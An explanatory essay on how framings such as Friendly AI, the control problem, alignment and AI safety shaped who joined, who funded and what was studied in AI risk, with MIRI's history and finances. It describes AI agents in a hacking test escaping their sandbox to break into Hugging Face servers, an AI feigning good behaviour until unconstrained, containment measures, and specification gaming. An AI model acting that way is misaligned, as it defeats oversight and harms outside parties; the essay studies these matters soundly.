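# How problem framings shaped coalitions, funding and research agendas in AI risk

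## How a name can change who joins, who pays and what is studied

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm. Since about 2000, a growing number of researchers, donors, companies and governments have worked to reduce it. Their names for this work have included friendly AI, the control problem, AI alignment, AI safety and AI security, some of them in use at the same time. People changed the name partly because they came to see the problem differently, and partly because they hoped to win over researchers, funders or officials who had been put off by the old name.

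A person who says "AI safety" may mean any or all of three dangers. First, an AI system may pursue a goal that its makers did not intend, because developers train current systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can reward something slightly different from the intended goal. Some researchers think that a very capable system with such a goal could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Second, people may do harm with a system that works as designed, for instance by breaking into computers or building a biological weapon. Third, AI may shift power in society without any accident or attacker, if it lets a government watch everyone or leaves a few companies in charge of most economic activity.

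A few organisations recur in the history of the names. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small research non-profit in California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group and grantmaker that works largely through conferences and open letters. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The AI laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems and employ many of the people who study their dangers. The government institutes test such systems. Britain and the United States announced theirs in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes and renamed both in 2025.

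### What a frame does

A label is the short name a group gives its problem or field. It usually carries a frame, a description of the problem that makes one definition, cause and remedy stand out over others. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) wrote that frames define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

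Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved (200 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of saving all 600), 72 percent chose the certain option. When they were described as deaths (400 for certain, or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die), 22 percent did. The options were identical, so only the wording can explain the reversal. The effect of a name change in AI is rarely this easy to isolate, because people who change the name tend to change the programme a little too.

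An AI case shows the four functions at work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skill escaped their sandbox, the closed environment that should have held them, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently after information about the test itself. An engineer and a security official could describe the episode like this:

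| Function | As an engineering fault | As a security threat |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | A system pursued a goal its makers did not want | An intruder got into a company's servers |
| Name the cause | Training and test design that rewarded the wrong behaviour | Unknown software flaws and weak containment |
| Judge it | The developer deployed something it did not understand | The break-in was a hostile act, and the developer failed to guard against it |
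| Propose a remedy | Better training, better tests, a delay until both exist | Patches, isolation, monitoring, rules on access |

Someone who accepts the first description will want to fund machine-learning researchers, while someone who accepts the second will call in cybersecurity firms and perhaps an intelligence agency. Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave out the complaint that a few private companies decide whether and when to run such agents. Entman thought that what a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. He observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage weighed war now against sanctions with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

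Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, want researchers to distinguish the two by intent: safety deals with unintended harm, security with deliberate attack. In their analogy from computer networks, a checksum (a short number computed from a message) lets the receiver notice if random noise has garbled the message. An attacker who rewrites the message can also recompute the checksum, so against attackers the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A funder who confuses the two kinds of problem may therefore pay for the wrong tool. The distinction seems right for most cases. It works less well for the Hugging Face break-in, which no criminal or hostile state ordered, though the company still faced something that searched for flaws and exploited them on purpose.

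None of this shows that a frame influences its audience. Entman warned that readers bring their own ideas to a text and may not adopt its frame. There is little direct evidence about AI, and most of it comes from surveys. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, showed about 1,200 British adults the names and descriptions of several causes. "AI safety" was among the best liked, and "longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, came last by a wide margin. In a separate American study, the organisation showed some people only the term, others only a description and others both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, which suggests that people disliked the idea and not just the word. Rethink Priorities also set up six prediction markets on its results, and four of them favoured the wrong answer. The studies were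 pilots and the organisation urges caution, but the market results are a reason to distrust confident guesses about which word will appeal.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. The authors work for advocacy and campaign organisations that have a stake in the answer, and people who respond well to a message may still not join a campaign.

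### Umbrella terms and coalition magnets

Two ideas from the social sciences describe how a name can influence scientists, donors and officials, who are most of the people who matter to a young research field. One is the umbrella term, a broad name under which different research programmes can seek money and recognition together. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe how one forms. Scientists present their work as a promise to society, while officials look for fields whose funding they can justify in public. If both settle on the same word, programmes, institutes and journals form around it, and the word becomes hard for researchers to drop.

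Nanotechnology is their main case. In the 1990s the only grand vision attached to the word came from Eric Drexler, whose Foresight Institute promoted "molecular manufacturing", the construction of objects molecule by molecule. Many scientists working at that scale were content to call their subject materials science or chemistry. Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, began bringing federal agencies together in 1997, and in 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Other governments hurried to match it. Scientists used the word in their proposals, and institutes put it in their names.

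Once the word "nanotechnology" attracted funding, it mattered who could use it, and Drexler lost out when the new mainstream dismissed molecular manufacturing as science fiction. The scientists who stayed in the field were also worse off, though later and to a lesser degree, because by the end of the 2000s funders wanted useful results. In their second case, sustainability research, Rip and Voß also describe a grey zone in which people relabelled existing work only to qualify for grants. The number of projects under a new name can therefore rise even if nobody does new work.

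In 2016, the political scientists Béland and Cox studied the same sort of vagueness in politics. They call an idea a coalition magnet when it is vague or attractive enough for groups with different interests to support it. They argue that somebody with influence must also use the idea to build the coalition. Sustainability is one of their examples too, which shows how close coalition magnets are to umbrella terms. The main difference is that a coalition magnet brings together political groups rather than researchers and their funders.

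Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, applied the idea to childcare. They asked why Germany and South Korea expanded public provision for young children further and for longer than England and Japan. They argued that German and Korean reformers presented childcare as a solution to several national problems at once, so employers and conservatives could back it for their own reasons. The study is useful here because it also addresses rival explanations. Social and demographic pressure was not obviously greater in Germany and Korea. Strong left-wing parties cannot be the reason, since centre-right governments carried out the largest expansions. Competition for votes explains why the subject came up, but not how far reform went. However, the study covers only four countries, and the contrast between them is not equally sharp on every measure. Between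 2005 and 2018, for example, the share of under-threes enrolled rose from 17 to 38 percent in Germany and from 16 to 32 percent in Japan.

The drawback of a broad name, such as "AI safety", appears later, when its supporters have to agree on what it covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that many in the field would accept a broad definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects who works with whom, how researchers set priorities and whom governments consult as experts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) lists possible harms of tying the term closely to human extinction: researchers with other motives may feel shut out, the public may think the field studies nothing else, and people who doubt the extinction argument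 may resist safety measures in general.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but another group of researchers who also worked on harm from AI attacked it for neglecting damage the industry was already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the quarrel between the "ethics" and "alignment" camps and warn that both are partly caricatures. One complaint from the ethics side is that extinction risk draws attention and funding away from present harms, but some on the alignment side deny that this imbalance exists.

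Researchers disagree about how to repair the term "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini would widen it to include every harm from AI, and have researchers on social and catastrophic harms work together. Lin and colleagues would narrow it, because a wide term hides which expertise a given danger requires. The same term has usually been used for both policy and hiring, but a parliament choosing witnesses probably does better with the wide sense, and a laboratory hiring someone to stop the theft of its models does better with the narrow one.

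### Testing whether the name was the cause

Every change of name in AI risk raises the same questions. Who joined, and who stayed away? Who paid? Which parts of the problem moved to the centre of research? What did people say for and against the word at the time? The hardest question is whether the word had anything to do with the result, and it breaks down into four checks:

- Did membership, money or research topics change after the name did, and not before?
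- Do the people who joined, paid or changed subject say that the name was a reason?
- What stayed the same under the new name?
- Does a rival cause, such as better AI, new money or an election, fit the dates equally well?

Nanotechnology shows why one check is not enough. Publishers had launched 18 journals in the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010. The main difficulty in crediting the name for this growth is that it took off together with a large American budget. Switzerland, Germany and Sweden were also funding such research already in the mid-1990s, and the discoveries later used as its highlights, the scanning tunnelling microscope and the carbon molecules known as fullerenes, date from the 1980s and owed nothing to the label. The name probably helped agencies that seldom cooperated to act together, but it is much harder to say how many of the journals would have appeared if the same money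 had come under another name.

Causes other than the name are just as strong in AI. Heads of government took up "AI safety" in 2023, amid rapid progress in systems that generate text and images. Researchers had adopted the term years earlier, so it cannot explain the timing. It may still explain why the new public bodies were safety institutes and not, say, institutes for AI ethics. Britain and the United States then renamed those bodies within a year of new governments taking office, so the elections are an obvious possible cause of the renaming.

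Testimony from participants can also mislead, because people who chose a name like to think it worked, and people who disliked it may blame it for failures that had other causes. The strongest evidence is probably the kind that Mohun Himmelweit and Lee looked for, which is support from someone who had good reason to oppose or ignore the cause and who said the new description was why they supported it.

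The table lists the main labels by date. Each date is for the text or event that made the label known in this field, and several of the words are older.

| Date | Label | Who brought it in | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Friendly AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Very capable AI that reliably benefits people, and the research to produce it |
| 2002 | Existential risk | The philosopher Nick Bostrom | Human extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential |
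| 2014 | Control problem | Bostrom | How a project can control what a superintelligence it builds would do |
| Mid-2010s | AI alignment | MIRI and academic researchers, then the laboratories | Making AI systems pursue what people intend or value |
| 2015–2016 | AI safety | The Future of Life Institute and laboratory researchers; governments from 2023 | Preventing harm from AI, or extinction-level harm alone |
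| 2023 | Loss of control | Governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain | AI systems operating outside anyone's control |
| 2024 | Systemic risk | The European Union, in its AI Act | Large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models |
| 2025 | AI security | The British government | Risks that involve attackers, crime or national security |

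## Friendly AI, 2001 to 2014

Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. "Singularity" here means the point at which machines smarter than people start to change the world faster than anyone can predict. The founders wanted to reach that point and to do so safely. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, they wrote on the institute's tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

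Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI", with a capital F, as a technical term for AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He expected such a system to redesign itself and soon pass the human level, which ruled out many obvious safeguards. Confinement, or a false belief that kept the machine obedient, would fail once it became clever enough, so the AI itself had to have the right goals.

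### Which values, and how to make them last

Yudkowsky split the task of building Friendly AI into content, acquisition and structure. For an AI that runs a city's traffic, one of his examples, content is what the AI should do, for instance keep accidents as low as possible. Acquisition is its ability to learn this, perhaps by asking its programmers about hypothetical cases. Structure is whatever makes it try to learn this, and keep trying after it has rewritten its own code. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because any AI has to acquire and use knowledge.

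Yudkowsky called the content of an AI's goals the icing on the cake, although most people would start there because it is what they disagree about. He argued that programmers will almost certainly make mistakes, and that an AI that treats their instructions as final can never correct those mistakes. He wanted the AI to treat what programmers said as evidence about the right goal, much as it would treat a sensor reading, so that it could later conclude that they had been wrong. He argued that an error of content would be a small risk with this design.

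In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) returned somewhat reluctantly to the content of an AI's goals. He compared people who argued about it to revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions. By then he described the technical work as keeping a goal fixed while the system rewrites itself, and specifying a goal that would not lead the system to wipe out humanity. He thought specifying the goal was the hard part. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces, which would satisfy the goal it had learned but would not be what anyone wanted.

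Yudkowsky's proposal for content starts from an example. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but Yudkowsky calls B his "volition" because he would choose it if he knew. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of people might cancel a weak, confused one of 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop in a way that people can see.

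This way of putting the problem favoured mathematics over experiment, since nobody had a self-improving AI to experiment on. In November 2012 the institute held what MIRI (2013) later called its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection (a system's reasoning about itself). Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that keeping a goal fixed under self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, but the institute later spent much of its effort on questions of this kind. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, became another main subject. All four people at the workshop later co-wrote, with others, a paper on programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma after proving facts about each other.

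Work on Friendly AI rarely dealt with faults in existing systems, though there were exceptions. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, has a section on problems that might arise in the near future, before it turns to machines close to human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to deal with misuse itself. It would refuse to target cigarette adverts for an advertising company or to design weapons for a nanotechnology laboratory.

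He opposed regulation outright. He thought legislators would choose rules that merely sounded unbreakable, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. He also argued that no court could check whether a programmer had followed the theory, and that the most advanced projects would have the best researchers anyway. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) listed this opposition to regulation first among his objections and called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. Hibbard's own term for the aim was "safe AI".

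The early neglect of policy came from Yudkowsky's view of governments rather than from the word "Friendly", and he would probably have held that view whatever the research was called. In 2010 the law professor John McGinnis also used the word, but he wanted the government to fund the research, on the model of the American National Institutes of Health. MIRI itself now campaigns for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI.

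### Donors, summits and a web forum

Yudkowsky's first readers were mostly transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He announced his work on their mailing lists, and the institute sponsored their conferences in 2004 and 2005. *Creating Friendly AI* carried endorsements from Drexler, who advocated molecular manufacturing, and from Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the software company Webmind. Goertzel became the institute's research director in 2007, and a year later the institute helped him start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. The coalition at this stage therefore included people who mainly wanted to build such a system.

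The donors came largely from the technology industry. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in gifts in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the board of advisers. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 five years later. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Thiel's foundation, Tallinn and Evans among donors of at least $500,000 each, although those totals include gifts made after 2014.

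The sums were small for an organisation that aimed to shape the future of humanity. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the institute's tax filings. Total income also includes investment income and gains or losses from selling assets.

| Year | Donations | Programme income | Total income | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
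| 2010 | 756 | 159 | 915 | 201 |
| 2011 | 664 | 282 | 946 | 321 |
| 2012 | 1,006 | 295 | 1,634 | 428 |
| 2013 | 1,329 | 1 | 1,722 | 301 |
| 2014 | 1,238 | 7 | 1,128 | 438 |

Judging by salaries, the institute probably had well under ten full-time employees in 2014. Yudkowsky earned about $103,000 that year and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, $67,000. The remaining money would have paid about four more people at Muehlhauser's salary.

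In 2011, programme income made up 30 percent of the institute's total income. It fell to almost nothing once the institute gave up the Singularity Summit, a conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012, so most of it probably came from tickets. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first Summit, at Stanford University, as a coming-out party for transhumanism. That reputation can't have helped the institute with sober academics, but it did attract a paying audience.

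Yudkowsky's writing on rationality helped the institute find researchers and donors. In 2003 he told supporters that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. He wrote the material as blog posts instead, first on *Overcoming Bias*, which the economist Robin Hanson had started, and then on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky set up in February 2009. Many of the visiting fellows whom the institute invited from that year on had first heard of it through LessWrong, and it later hired some of the fellows as researchers. The *Timeline* records that at least four of the major donors of 2013 had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. Many of these people came for essays or stories about how to think and learned about Friendly AI later, so the name itself probably did little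 to recruit them.

### "Friendly" and "Singularity" as liabilities

In 2001 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone else talked of "restraining" or "controlling" AIs, which he called the adversarial attitude. People with this attitude assumed that an AI would naturally want dominance, as a human might, and that engineers must restrain it. He thought that evolution had given people such drives and that an AI would lack them unless somebody put them in. In his view, if an AI ever stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost. He chose the word "Friendly" to fit this view, since it described what the AI wanted rather than what its makers could prevent.

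In everyday English, however, a friendly machine is a pleasant one with feelings. Yudkowsky had to explain that he meant only behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, not a copy of the human instinct for friendship. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), told general readers that the term meant "nice rather than hostile" and contrasted it with the evil machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. Readers who took "friendly" in its everyday sense would therefore imagine a humanlike character, which was the mistake Yudkowsky wanted them to avoid. By 2004 he was also warning that "AI" was misleading and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

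The institute began to hedge about the word "Friendly" long before it changed its own name. In 2007 it rewrote its mission, replacing "Friendly" with "safe, stable, and self-modifying". It still used the old word, though, and as late as December 2011 Muehlhauser launched a website called Friendly-AI.com.

Few academic researchers joined. People seldom publish their reasons for ignoring a small institute, but the few objections on record are mostly to the idea itself, not to the institute's choice of words. In 2011 Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the technology journal *The New Atlantis*, argued that nobody could ever guarantee friendly behaviour, because that would require great powers of prediction and agreement on how to value the outcomes. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in the *Guardian* in 2014 that human-level AI was about as hard as faster-than-light travel, and that there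 was no need to obsess about superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, questioned in 2012 whether such speculative work could produce measurable results.

The field did not ignore the term completely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Friendly AI and Yudkowsky in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. They described the problem as designing checks and balances for systems that will learn and change. Students who had never heard of the Summit could read about the idea there under its original name.

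### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit. MIRI (2013) announced that it had agreed to change its name as part of the deal, so that people would not confuse the two organisations. It did some market research before choosing the new name. Researchers said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that a name should be general because an organisation's work can change. MIRI pointed to the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as models. It acknowledged that its own new name did not describe its work in any detail, but considered this an advantage.

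This is the best direct evidence that a name put researchers off, but it is weak. The institute did not name the researchers or say how many it had asked, and it reported their views in an announcement meant to persuade supporters to accept the change. The researchers were also talking about the name of an employer rather than the name of the problem, "Friendly AI", which stayed in use until MIRI switched to "aligned" in late 2014.

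The institute changed much more than its name that winter. It had already handed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and without the Summit it could concentrate on research. When it opened a new website in February, MIRI (2013) said the design reflected a recent shift away from "movement-building". A researcher who came to view the institute more favourably in 2013 could have been responding to any of these changes.

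The change of name had no obvious effect on donations. They rose by about 32 percent in 2013, but they had risen by 51 percent the year before, under the old name, and in 2014 they fell by 7 percent. They reached $5.8 million only in 2017, when Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors gave large sums. Two of the four participants in the workshop of November 2012 worked at Google and a third, Paul Christiano, was at the University of California, Berkeley, so having "Singularity" in the old name did not deter them from attending.

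### Was AI simply too weak?

The main rival explanation is that AI before 2012 was too limited for most researchers to worry about. Some of the evidence comes from Yudkowsky himself, who in 2001 pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above human ability that sank slowly as computers improved. A researcher who agreed with him could reasonably have left Friendliness to a later generation. Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel also fits this explanation, since he was objecting to how remote such AI was, and the objection would apply equally to "safe AI" or "aligned AI".

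The dates also fit this explanation better, though not perfectly. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began to spend heavily on the method. Interest in AI risk grew over the next few years. But the institute changed its name only months after the contest, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so the order of events doesn't show which of them caused the interest to grow. The institute's 2007 mission rewrite is a better test, because it replaced "Friendly" with "safe" while AI was still weak, and no influx of academic researchers followed. The test is still imperfect, since the institute kept the word "Singularity" and went on using "Friendly AI" in its research.

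Most researchers probably stayed away because AI was still weak, and the names mattered mainly to the few who were already interested and had a reputation to protect. But the weakness of AI was such an obstacle partly because of how Yudkowsky had defined the problem. In 2005 a machine-learning researcher could measure how often a spam filter went wrong, but had no self-improving system whose goals anyone could test. If the institute had presented everyday faults as an early form of the same problem, researchers could have started work on it at once, though the institute might then have lost the donors and recruits who had come for the Singularity.

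## From control to alignment

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described the danger as the control problem, "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do", without using the word "Friendly". Critics used the phrase too. *Don't worry about superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's definition, then argues that people should assume they will solve the problem and should not let fear of a very improbable disaster delay the benefits of AI.

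Bostrom borrowed the idea of a principal-agent problem from economics. It arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who may want something different. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to his book, summarises two such problems in AI development. The first, which is familiar to employers, is between the sponsor of an AI project and the people who build the AI. The second is between the builders and the AI itself. Builders cannot solve it just by watching how the AI behaves, since a clever enough system could behave well until it no longer had to.

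That leaves them two kinds of remedy. Capability control limits what the AI can do. Builders may cut it off from the outside world ("boxing"), keep it ignorant or slow ("stunting"), or set hidden tests that shut it down if it crosses a line ("tripwires"). Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants, as Yudkowsky had proposed. Bostrom's term therefore also covered the confinement that Yudkowsky had ruled out. But the reading guide warns that boxing and stunting may only buy time until somebody less careful builds an unconstrained system.

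### The switch of October and November 2014

MIRI was drafting a research agenda that autumn. Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications, later checked the drafts and found that they still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI had already used the adjective before it became the name, writing of systems "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

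Bensinger has also explained why MIRI changed terms. He wrote that MIRI had always meant "Friendly AI" to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim, but the name made the problem sound purely about giving an AI good values. MIRI wanted a more neutral word that implied less. Bensinger wrote this years later, but his account is more believable because he also admitted that the change went badly in some ways.

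MIRI announced the finished agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Of their six research topics, only value learning concerned which goals to give the system. Four concerned how to design an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, and the other concerned agents that would let their programmers correct mistakes.

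Soares and Fallenstein did not trust testing alone, and gave the example of a search algorithm that researchers had used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. They concluded that a more intelligent system would find stranger shortcuts, and that its designers needed a theory of why it would work before they built it.

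This was much the same research that MIRI had done under the old name, and at first the new word mainly changed how MIRI described it to outsiders. The list included decision theory and also reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, a topic that continued the institute's earlier work on self-modifying systems.

### Who coined the word?

In the same weeks, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor and textbook author, argued in a short online essay, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), that the danger came from competent decisions made for the wrong goal. A system that maximises a score will often push anything the score leaves out to an extreme. If people care about one of those things, they get what they asked for rather than what they wanted, like King Midas. Russell wanted AI researchers to build "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence.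 He added that they would have to solve this "value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people.

Accounts of where the term came from differ. Bensinger recalled that Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014. Yudkowsky also credited Russell, but only with "value alignment problem", which he took to name one part of the field. Someone else remembered Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the whole field. When asked at an event, Russell said he had not coined the term. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an earlier candidate, a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter that had only 18 citations.

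Most of this makes sense if Russell passed on a phrase he had not invented. The dates are not enough to establish who influenced whom. His essay is dated 14 November, between MIRI's two drafts, but that may be the date of the online debate he was replying to, and readers noticed that his reply appeared later than the others.

### Four definitions

MIRI and Russell, as Bensinger later put it, failed to coordinate on what "alignment" meant, and Christiano then gave the word another meaning. The table compares Bostrom's control problem with the three main senses of alignment by applying each to an AI that wants to harm the company running it but cannot, because it works on an isolated computer and people check everything it produces.

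| Term | What counts as success | The hostile AI that cannot do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Control problem (Bostrom) | The project controls what its superintelligence does, by limiting its powers or shaping its motives | Success, for as long as the limits hold |
| Value alignment (Russell) | The system's goals match human values | Failure |
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | The system is trying to do what its operators want | Failure |
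| Outcome alignment (Yudkowsky) | Running the system produces good results in the world | Success, if the results really are good |

Russell and Christiano agree about the hostile AI but would disagree about one that makes an honest mistake. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for his employer because he believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because he is trying to do what she wants. Knowing her tastes better would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The error matters more in Russell's sense of alignment, because the assistant is pursuing something she does not value.

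Christiano deliberately kept his definition narrow. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described alignment as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". In 2018 he had listed disasters he would not count as failures of alignment. In one, somebody threatens to blow up the world unless a well-meaning AI hands over what they want, and the AI gives in when it should have refused. He thought people would face such dilemmas with or without AI, and that the techniques for solving them would have little to do with making an AI mean well. Another participant in the discussion replied that he would count every case on the list as an alignment failure.

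Yudkowsky's sense of "alignment" is the broadest. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines the topic as how to develop advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and includes the debate about how fast an AI's abilities might grow. People later called this sense "outcome alignment" to distinguish it from Christiano's.

Even supporters of the broad sense exclude some research. Bensinger would count work on making a murderous AI too limited to succeed, so that it has to cooperate, as alignment research, though he is not optimistic about that approach. He would not normally count research on how to disconnect an AI's computer from the internet, because that changes the AI's surroundings and not the AI. Whether the hostile system in the table meets this standard depends on how its operators restrain it, not only on its results.

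Critics found it absurd to call an AI aligned when it would kill everyone if it could. Bensinger answered that two countries can be aligned because their circumstances push them together, without either caring much about the other. Both uses of "aligned" are normal English, which is probably why the word spread so easily among people who disagreed.

### The case against "control", "safety" and "alignment"

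Yudkowsky had objected to "control" since 2001. In his 2015 article, he compared an AI to a rocket, which engineers have to point in some direction as a normal part of the job. He argued that "control" suggests the rocket is already pointing the wrong way and engineers must wrestle with it. He also disliked "AI safety", a term then spreading, because it made the work sound like an add-on. In his view, nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what makes a bridge good.

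Christiano had used "control" without much trouble, including in the name of his blog, *AI Control*. *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (Christiano, 2016) still used the three words for different problems. In 2017 Bensinger started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used these terms, and proposed "alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Bensinger then clarified that he meant only the second principal-agent problem, between people and the AI. Christiano agreed and renamed the blog *AI Alignment*. He later wrote that he had no strong feelings about terminology and had gone along with the others.

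This is unusually clear evidence about a change of name, because Christiano had little reason to exaggerate its importance. He did not change his research topic or find a new funder because of it. He narrowed the meaning slightly, since keeping a dangerous AI in a secure box had counted as solving the control problem but would not align the AI. He thought a tentative consensus already favoured giving the AI the right motives over boxing it.

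"Control" also had defenders. *Scalable AI control*, an essay on methods that keep working as AI improves, recommends its title as probably more acceptable to a broad audience than "the superintelligence control problem", which suggests the off-putting word may have been "superintelligence". Russell tried "robustly beneficial AI" and "provably beneficial AI" before returning to "control" for the subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. More recently, "AI control" has come to mean work on limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do, and the French safety centre CeSIA's textbook uses it in roughly this way.

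"Safety" was easier for newcomers to understand. In the LessWrong discussion of the two terms, a teacher who covered the subject in an economics course at Smith College wrote that "AI safety" was far clearer to people who did not know the issues. Yudkowsky's bridge argument gives engineers a reason to dislike "safety", but it doesn't help a student guess what "alignment" means.

The most serious argument against "alignment" was that almost anything might count under Yudkowsky's definition, which Christiano called "absolutely terrible" for that reason. Most people in AI believe their work helps AI produce good outcomes, including people who make models more powerful and people who study whether the gains from AI reach the poor. Under Yudkowsky's definition they can all claim to work on alignment, and anyone who disagrees has to argue about the future of the world to settle what the word means.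 Christiano thought researchers should name the problem they want to work on and then argue separately that it is important.

Bensinger replied that a neat technical concept can distract people from the result they need. He thought this risk mattered more as very capable AI came closer, and that the field had less need than before to package its ideas for outsiders.

Wei Dai, another longtime participant in these debates, saw a different problem with the narrow definition. He thought it was urgent to help people understand their own values and to protect those values from manipulation by AI. Christiano's definition treated much of that work as part of the AI's general competence rather than "alignment", which made it sound less important. Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have defended his own by calling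 the excluded problems less urgent.

Christiano's sense of "alignment" seems better for planning research because it lets people say that a project is not alignment work. But Dai was right that a field tends to neglect what its name leaves out. Their exchange is one of the few in which both sides openly discuss using a word to steer research.

### Professors, grants and laboratory teams

A reader of Russell's 2014 essay saw that the new phrase might appeal to business. He imagined a company whose trading program rewrites its own code. The owners would want proof that its goal was still to make them money, so they might pay for research on "goal alignment" even if they had no interest in the fate of humanity. MIRI could do the same mathematics for them as for people who were concerned about that fate.

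The first large sum for the new programme came from philanthropy. In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. That is about $1.1 million a year, nearly as much as MIRI had raised from all its donors in 2014. Later grants added more than $12 million. The centre drew faculty from Cornell, Michigan and Princeton as well as Berkeley. Established academics like these had mostly stayed away from Friendly AI.

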